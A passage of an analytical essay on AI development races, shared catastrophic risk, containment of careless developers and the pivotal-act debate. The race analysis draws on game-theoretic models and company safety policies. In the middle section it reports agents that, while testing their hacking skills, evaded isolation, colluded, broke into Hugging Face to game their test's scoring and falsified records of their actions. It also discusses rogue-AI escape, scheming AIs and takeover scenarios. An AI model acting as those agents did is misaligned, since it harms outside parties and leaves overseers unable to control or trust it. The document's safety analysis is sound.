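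However, this comparison holds the most reckless developer's preferences fixed. If a third developer joins the original two and values winning three times as much as they do, the risk rises from 6.7 to 15 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include someone very reckless, so extra developers could easily be harmful in practice.

In Polborn's model, every developer matches the most reckless one because they all share the same danger level, so the others can loosen their restrictions to match without adding risk. If developers can also fail independently, a careful developer that loosens its restrictions adds some risk of its own, which gives it a reason to hold back. But if it loosens them anyway, the total risk rises by more than the model implies.

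### A disaster that falls on winner and loser alike

It seems natural to expect developers to slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy ends the race. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
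- I is what it costs to deploy it.
- a is the chance that it is aligned.
- D is what a disaster would cost each player.
- S is the share of V that goes to whoever comes second.

The expected payoffs are:

- Going first: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)D − I
- Coming second: SaV − (1 − a)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − a)D, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)a), regardless of D.

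Suppose AGI is worth 50 billion dollars, costs 10 billion to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned. A disaster would cost each player 200 billion, and second place gets nothing. A player that goes first expects to lose 10 billion, while one that comes second expects to lose 40 billion, so both want to go first. If a disaster would cost each player 2,000 billion instead, the expected losses rise to 370 and 400 billion, so going first is still better by 30 billion.

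The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the range of AGI values at which players deploy despite an expected loss. In the original example, players start racing to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5 billion, but deploying brings an expected profit only above 62.5 billion. The region grows as D grows, because a worse disaster raises the second figure but not the first.

This argument assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and with the same chance of disaster. Neither can choose for both to wait, although that outcome would be worth zero, which is better than losing 10 billion. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND. In their model, each side chooses whether to develop AGI safely, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan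 replies that they describe the time before a race begins, and that once it is under way, each side expects the other to keep accelerating. They therefore disagree about whether one developer's restraint can make a rival's more likely.

If a player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, a larger potential disaster increases its incentive to deploy first instead of deterring it. Suppose the player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a disaster would cost it 200 billion, going first is worth an extra 20 billion to it because its own AGI seems less likely to cause one. That is more than the 10 billion cost of deployment, so it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

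If the player is right that its rival is less safe, going first reduces the risk. But both players can believe they are the safer one, and then each has a moral reason to hurry. Weakest-link reasoning could therefore make careful developers race harder, as in the reply Yudkowsky expected from other AGI researchers.

### Sharing the prize

Rivals who race because losing is much worse than winning could agree to narrow the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. Losing is then less bad because the winner keeps less, which works like lower enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a pledge to donate half of these profits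 would raise the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 if the companies value the donated money as highly as their own profits.

Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. They also noted that a company that AGI had made enormously powerful might be able to ignore its promise.

Sharing also works in Tan's model. In the original example, the players would no longer deploy too early if second place received about 44 per cent of AGI's value. Tan also suggests making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would require a penalty for a disaster of twice D. Nobody could pay that if D were the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still help.

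### What the models imply about a single project

With one developer there is no race, so the pressure described above disappears. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and Polborn found that a lone developer would choose a safer level of restriction than competing developers would.

In Polborn's model, a lone developer is safe partly because it wins the whole prize however tightly it restricts its AI, so it gains nothing by making the AI more powerful. A real project could gain a lot, since a more capable system might cure more diseases, win wars or repay the project's investors sooner.

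In Tan's model, when a project deploys AGI also depends on whose losses it counts. A project that excluded its rival and considered only its own losses would deploy once AGI was worth 62.5 billion. If the two merged and counted the losses of both, they would wait until it was worth 112.5 billion.

The models give different results for mergers that leave one rival outside. Going from five developers to two reduces the risk in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Polborn's model, the same change increases the risk unless the mergers also remove or restrain the most reckless developer.

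None of the three models includes the politics of merging. The teams with the most enmity have the most to gain from merging but are the least likely to agree to it. The models also treat safety purely as a handicap. But a bank or a hospital may refuse to buy an AI it cannot trust, and if enough customers do the same, competition could push developers towards more safety. That pressure is probably weakest for dangers customers cannot see, such as scheming.

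Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out regulation. In the example with a lead of 0.2, suppose the law required every team to have a safety level of at least 0.8. The runner-up could no longer go below that, so the leader could raise its own safety to 1 and still tie with it. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 per cent to practically zero without any merger. A real regulator would have to measure safety well enough to enforce such a rule, which is much harder than assuming a safety level in a model.

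### What companies have written about their rivals

Two leading companies, including OpenAI, have made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

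The condition about overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. But a second misaligned AI can cause its own catastrophe, unless it would fail only when the first one did. If every company adopted the clause, each could in principle lower its safety to just above that of the least careful company, which is close to Polborn's equilibrium.

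Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a more basic promise in February 2026. Its first safety policy, published in 2023, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

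Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a weakest-link argument. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study safety. Anthropic says this has not yet happened. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

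Several of its remaining promises depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

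The first promise resembles the Δ/e result, in which a larger lead allows more safety. None of the promises covers a close rival with weak protections, the case that most worries people who use weakest-link reasoning. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Competition was only one reason for the change. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the post introducing the new policy, the company also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could easily build the strictest protections alone (Anthropic, 2026). A company with no rivals would also face both of these problems.

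Companies have also copied each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. GovAI credits such policies with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. These laws could set the kind of minimum standard that the race models leave out.

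OpenAI became more cautious in some ways in the summer of 2026. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

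The pause is some evidence against Tan's prediction that a limited accident would not slow the race unless it led to new penalties or a shared prize. But it was one company's decision, and in November OpenAI said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It called for common safety thresholds that its rivals would also have to meet.

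## Whether careful developers can contain a careless one

A developer that holds back to make its AI safer has only until its rivals catch up. The size of that lead also affects whether careful developers can contain a careless one. If the careless company is five years behind, the others have time to learn what its AI will be able to do and to build defences, but they can do very little if it is five weeks behind.

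### How quickly others catch up

In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers measure how long other developers take to match the best models. They usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well.

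The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the leading models on that score. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is still shrinking.

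These figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, probably in part because developers tune their models to the public tests. An open-weight model can also match a fairly recent closed model while the newest one is well ahead. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the index used, but the best closed model scored 60. The comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

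A lack of computing power slows followers down less than one might expect. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In Epoch AI's data, it scores slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI released six months earlier. Moonshot used an estimated 1 per cent or so as much computing power to train it, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. Followers can reuse published methods, and some train their models on the answers of better ones. A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

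Computing power also limits how many copies of a model someone can run, so a small group that downloads a dangerous model could not run as many copies as a large company could, at least at first. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the best models by a year or less.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's guess. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. Within a year, at least seven other companies had released models that scored as high or higher: xAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta. The fifth did so in less than half the time Yudkowsky had allowed. Because Moonshot published its model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware could then run it.

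However, o3 could not destroy the world, and a company close to AGI might keep its methods secret or use its AI to speed up its own research and lengthen its lead. But if dangerous AI spreads as ordinary AI has, a guess of five more developers in two years is probably too low.

### How much developers differ in care

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades on the American grade-point scale, where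 F is 0 and A+ is 4.3.

The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
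| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The wide spread in scores supports step 3 of weakest-link reasoning, that developers differ in care. But even the best companies did badly on existential safety, the area that matters most for the argument, so the gap between the best and worst may be smaller for AGI than the overall scores suggest. The three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French, so no single country could deal with all of them.

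The scores are not probabilities, so they cannot go into the formula for total risk. They also depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to take official reports as true. It could not judge how well companies protect their models from theft, and it warns that its method may undervalue what is hard to measure, such as safety culture.

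The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares companies' written safety policies without scoring them. The policies cover similar dangers but require different responses. At the highest level of danger, Meta's policy is to stop developing the model, while Amazon's is to keep it from the public until it has suitable safeguards. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the policies rarely set a numerical limit on risk. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

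### A failure at a leading company

OpenAI, which the institute had ranked first for risk assessment, had a serious failure in July 2026, a month after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Faults in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main reason seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and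 about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but that the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The models involved included a prototype that OpenAI had built only for internal use and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). A safety policy that restricts only public releases would not have prevented the breach.

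Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems before OpenAI understood what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first revealed the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff and agents had stopped the activity and begun containment with open-source models before the two companies' teams were in contact. The programmer Simon Willison lists the later events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been a victim. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that its own agents were the attackers.

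This is encouraging for containment, because a defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's. One of the models Hugging Face used was GLM-5.2, which AISI had placed months behind the best closed models. But these agents were pursuing a better test score, not trying to survive or spread. Many of them also stopped on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, so Hugging Face's defences may only partly explain their containment.

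METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves it, according to CyberScoop. Careful companies may well make fewer mistakes, but they also tend to run the most capable models, whose mistakes can do the most harm.

### Attack and defence

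A rogue AI that did try to survive and spread would be harder to stop. How much harder depends on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to prevent the attack. Nuclear weapons strongly favour offence, because a single missile can destroy a city, so defenders would have to intercept every missile.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* applies this balance to the case for striking first. If defending is at least as easy as attacking, building defences makes at least as much sense as disabling a possible attacker. Striking first is necessary only if no realistic defence exists. But a hostile superintelligence would choose a weapon that people couldn't easily defend against. Defence is therefore also a weakest-link problem. If the AI could spread a disease instead, excellent computer security would help no more than one high dyke on Hirshleifer's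 island.

AI helps both attackers and defenders in hacking, because both must find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they consider it uncertain which side will gain more. Defenders can search their own programs before releasing them, but they also have to get each fix to every user, and attackers may study the fix before it arrives. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars per attack.

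After the break-in at Hugging Face, Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, called this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported both views.

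The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was pessimistic about defence in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He considered a world where some developers know how to keep AGIs under control but others can still build ones that escape. He doubted that the controlled AGIs could protect the world, even if they had far more resources, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. A rogue AGI could spread diseases or wreck power grids, and it might not need a functioning human society.

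The controlled AGIs would also face limits that a rogue one could ignore. Their owners have to obey laws, get permission and worry about public opinion, and the owners may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act quickly. For example, if an adequate defence meant inspecting computers all over the world, a careful company would probably refuse to act without permission, and governments might take years to agree.

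The opposing case is that a late rogue AI would face many aligned AIs that were built earlier and had more resources. Those systems might have spent months repairing important software, watching networks for unusual activity and helping to develop vaccines. They would also be doing most of the profitable work and using most of the computing power, so the rogue AI would have to compete with them for the resources it needed to grow. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano bases part of his objection to pivotal acts on this idea. AISI similarly regards the period before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that safe AI could make society more resilient.

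Rogue AIs might also reveal themselves early. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a misaligned AI that expects to be replaced may try to escape even if its chances are poor. Failed attempts would give people a warning while the AIs were still weak enough to stop.

Much of this disagreement is about how people would use a head start. Six months may be long enough for AI to find thousands of software flaws, but many hospitals and power companies take years to replace old equipment. People can also ignore warnings, as OpenAI's staff did two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The optimistic case also depends on the earlier AIs actually being aligned. If they were scheming, they might help the rogue AI or let it through.

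### What containment does to the total risk

The earlier example had five developers with risks of 2, 2, 5, 5 and 20 per cent. Those figures already allowed for containment. Suppose instead that they are the chances, fᵢ, that each developer loses control of an AI that would cause a global catastrophe if nobody stopped it. If others contain a share k of these failures, developer i's remaining risk is

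pᵢ = (1 − k)fᵢ

If other developers contain half of all failures, the five risks become 1, 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 10 per cent. The table shows the total risk, assuming the developers fail independently.

| Share of failures that others contain | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7% |
| 50% | 16.1% |
| 60% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 3.4% |

Containing 60 per cent of failures lowers the total risk slightly more than stopping the worst developer, which left a risk of 13.3 per cent. It also protects against failures at the other four companies, and nobody has to work out in advance which company is careless.

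In practice, some developers' failures would be easier to contain than others'. Suppose the worst developer is far behind, so that the other developers contain 90 per cent of its failures. Suppose also that half of the failures at the two 5 per cent developers can be contained, and none at the two most careful developers, which have the strongest AI. The total risk is then 10.5 per cent, and the worst developer contributes only 2 per cent, the same as each of the two most careful ones.

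If the worst developer is in the lead, and others can contain none of its failures but half of everyone else's, the total risk is 25.5 per cent, most of it from that one company. A careless developer therefore matters much more if it is ahead than if it is behind.

Containment does little about faults that all developers share, such as the hidden flaw in the earlier example of twenty developers with a common training method. If careful developers contained 90 per cent of the unrelated failures, the total risk would drop from 19.2 to 3 per cent. The shared flaw would account for a third of the remaining risk, and containing more of the other failures could never bring the total below 1 per cent.

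### When one careless developer is enough

Step 4 of weakest-link reasoning, that one failure anywhere is enough, assumes that k is close to zero. This would be true if a rogue AI could take over very quickly, say in a day, because people would have almost no time to notice it, agree on a response and act. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible. If a takeover required building factories or recruiting human helpers, it would probably take months and give people many chances to interrupt it.

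Those chances are worth less if attacking is much easier than defending. A rogue AI with a tiny share of the world's computing power might then do irreparable harm even after everyone knew about it. If defence is easier, the same AI would be more like a criminal gang, which can hurt many people without threatening civilisation.

A short lag between developers is dangerous when the careless one is behind, because the others have little time to prepare before it catches up. But it helps if the leading company fails, since its rivals then have AI nearly as strong as the one they need to stop. A long lag gives the leader more time to build defences against other developers' failures, but leaves nobody able to contain a failure by the leader.

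AI risk is closest to a weakest-link problem if takeover is fast, attack is easier than defence and a careless developer is close behind the careful ones. If takeover is slow, defence is practical and careful developers have had time to prepare, the world can survive some failures, and the number of careful developers matters more than how careless the worst one is. This is the case in the first row of Yudkowsky's table, where a majority of friendly AIs can protect against a minority of unfriendly ones.

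Even then, containment could fail if there were too many misaligned AIs to stop. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that some researchers think humanity could permanently lose power if many businesses, though a small share of the total, deployed misaligned AIs that were only somewhat capable. Defenders would face thousands of small failures at once, and stopping any one of them would make little difference.

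In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AIs could not yet escape human control for good, but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. If those skills improve gradually, defenders can learn from failures like the one at Hugging Face. The sharp jumps in intelligence that Yudkowsky expected would give them far less chance to learn, because they might not recover from their first failure to contain an AI.

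## Pivotal acts: using the first safe AGI to stop other projects

If people might not recover from their first failure to contain an AI, they cannot safely wait for a careless developer to fail. In a pivotal act, the first careful developer to build a safe AGI would use it to stop all other developers before one of them fails.

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in 2022, in items 4 to 7 of his list of reasons to expect disaster. He rejects each of the gentler options, which leaves a pivotal act as the only one.

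### Why Yudkowsky thought one developer had to stop the rest

Yudkowsky's fourth item is that an agreement among the leading developers not to build AGI would only delay the deadline. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so increasingly weak groups become able to build AGI with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Restraint by the big companies would remove the deadline only if both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He saw little sign of even that restraint, since the AI chiefs at some large companies openly scorned worries about AGI, and he gave Facebook's AI research group as an example.

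A careful developer might instead build an AI too weak to be dangerous and use it only for harmless work. In the fifth item, Yudkowsky replies that a sponge is also very safe, but owning one does not prevent Facebook from destroying the world when it catches up six months later. Owning a harmless AI would not prevent that either. Turchin and colleagues would call the harmless AI a local solution.

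The sixth item is the pivotal act. While only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to do something large enough to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky's usual example was to "burn all GPUs" (the chips that do most of the calculations in AI). He used it to show roughly how much power an act would need, and he considered it a mild overestimate. He never proposed doing it, and he thought aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly hard, because the AI would have to hunt for chips all over a very complicated world. He said that every real candidate he knew of was politically unacceptable, so he chose an example he could honestly deny supporting.

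Yudkowsky used the same example to test alignment research by asking whether a proposed way to make AI safe would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thought many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because the system would be too weak to do that or because a system powerful enough would no longer be easy to align.

In the seventh item, he denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. People can't stop all dangerous AI projects without AI's help, because the people running those projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. An AI that could stop the projects would have to do things its owners could not work out for themselves, and such an AI is dangerous if it is misaligned. It would also have to succeed at the first attempt, because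 other people would notice a practice run at something like burning all the GPUs.

This argument is strong when rivals will resist whatever happens. It is weaker when people fail to do something only because it takes too long. Thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer might repair the world's software faster than all human engineers could. Rivals can also change their minds. A limited AI might produce evidence that alarms governments, or make it easy to track chips and enforce a halt. Yudkowsky's seventh item therefore relies on the claim in step 5 of the weakest-link reasoning that persuasion and ordinary regulation will not reach every developer in time.

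### Critch's objections to planning an attack

By April 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had heard dozens of people argue for a forcible shutdown. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen were serious. His reply, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), accepts most of what they believed. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless people align it extremely carefully, and that if the first developer builds a safe AGI and the world lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually.

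He denies that the first developer must therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. The people he was answering usually wrote "if the group allows" other projects to continue, which he changed to "if the world allows". Someone has to stop reckless projects, but it need not be the company that built the first AGI. That company will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential people who had not believed in the danger, and those people can help regulate AI.

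Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down all its rivals needs employees who are willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with such a team, and its members would start to distrust each other as it grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. A chief executive might reasonably worry that employees willing to attack other companies for the greater good would one day attack the company they work for.

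Employees also change jobs, so rivals would hear about the plan. They would then have reason to fear for their property, their chance to try their own ideas about alignment, and even their physical safety. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if fear of an attack raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster when the leader has a lead of 0.2 would rise from 60 to 80 per cent, even if the attack never came.

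A commenter on Critch's post doubted this effect because companies already have so many other reasons to race. That may be true of companies competing for customers, but a government that learned of a private plan to disable its country's computers could do much more than speed up its own AI programme.

Critch thinks humanity should have an emergency means of forcibly disabling hardware, in case an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning and building it. Destroying other people's property is frightening even when people do it, and an AGI that carried out or even recommended such destruction might be deceiving its owners.

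### Would governments act in time?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought Critch was far too hopeful about outsiders. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned this research despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulation. He expected AI to be harder to ban because people already know why plagues are bad and because gain-of-function research makes nobody rich. He also thought Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth believed aiming for a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed.

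Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the pivotal act without considering the preparation it requires. An organisation would have to spend years intending to carry out the act, Critch argued, and the comparison should include the fear this causes. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping work on making AI more capable, though there was still no ban and he did not expect one.

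AI developers have since moved further than governments. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Clark says its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

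These requests fit Critch's prediction that growing evidence would make cooperation easier. But they come mostly from people who build AI, and his argument depends on outsiders responding. Wentworth doubted that governments would respond, and the requests don't show whether they will.

### Changing course in many steps

In June 2022, Critch described an alternative to pivotal acts in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. One institution could impose that change through a pivotal act, or many institutions could bring it about in separate steps through a pivotal process.

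Critch gave the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would be much more secure, and a widely spread network of equipment would physically shut down any machines that seemed to be running rogue AIs. Several countries and companies could each design, build or install a part of it in their own territory. He left open whether this system would be enough to make the world safe.

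He thought a process would be safer than an act because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier in some ways, since nobody would have to recruit saboteurs or alarm others by planning to change the world alone. He did not predict that it would succeed, and he admitted that it would involve solving many coordination problems.

Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network and monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure they would stay friendly to their citizens. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening. He thought Critch's emergency means of disabling hardware was obviously impossible to arrange in real life, and suggested that Critch try getting gain-of-function research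 banned first.

Other readers raised technical doubts. Software that can recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, and complicated software usually has flaws, which a sufficiently capable AI might exploit to disable the alarm before anyone could respond. There would also be false alarms. If equipment in the United States detected what looked like a rogue AI in China, shutting it down could start a war.

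Yudkowsky is right that the immune system would involve coercion. Any rule against building AGI needs a way to deal with people who break it, as tax law does. But his reply is mostly about the finished system, while Critch's argument is mostly about how people would build it. Police and kidnappers both use force, but citizens can vote on police powers and challenge an arrest in court. People who build a system in stages can also change it if an early stage goes badly, which they can't do with a single worldwide act.

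The timetable is a more serious problem for Critch. If five more developers can build dangerous AI within two years of the first, negotiations that take ten years will finish too late. A reader of the first post suggested thinking of technical and political ability as partial substitutes. Someone with unlimited technical ability could make the world safe without persuading anyone, and a ruler with unlimited political power could do it without new technology. Real plans need some of each, so they require more technical work if diplomacy is slow.

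Some critics would drop the term "pivotal" altogether. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection that stop faults from spreading, and these critics expect AI safety to work in much the same way. Defenders of the term reply that the layers must together end the danger, and that many helpful measures might still leave one careless developer free to carry on.

### Many small reductions in risk

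Paul Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky. He argues that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger from AI without any particular act being pivotal. He still thinks powerful AIs could well take control from humans permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that stopping everyone from building them would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed.

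Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is. They could also take up the resources that a misaligned AI would need to grow, which Christiano calls "free energy". In the earlier example of five developers, suppose that better research halves each developer's chance of losing control of its AI, and that others contain 60 per cent of the remaining failures. The total risk then falls from 30.7 to 6.7 per cent, even though all five are still building AGI.

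Christiano expects such gains because he thinks AI will improve fairly gradually. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with some extraordinary new technology, slightly weaker AIs will already have transformed research, including alignment research. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps, which would leave the weaker AIs little time to help. *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky*, by a researcher whose views are generally closer to Yudkowsky's, traces many of their disputes to this one.

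The reviewer shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it assumes too much and tends to start political arguments. The reviewer prefers "AI defence system", which leaves open what form the protection would take, but still thinks alignment research has to produce an AI capable enough to be useful in such a defence. Yudkowsky's objection to the harmless but useless AI therefore still applies under the new name.

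Christiano also objects to how much power a pivotal act would require. A company able to restrict powerful computers everywhere, against the will of governments, could impose almost any other policy on the world. States would correctly see that as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is.

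Christiano thinks anyone who prefers this route to ordinary political influence would need to be extremely confident about the details of politics. He accepts that a worldwide policy of this kind would be an unusual success historically, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route. Wentworth's comparison has a similar weakness, because a unilateral act might be easier than a treaty and still be very unlikely to work.

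### Reaching every rival, and keeping them stopped

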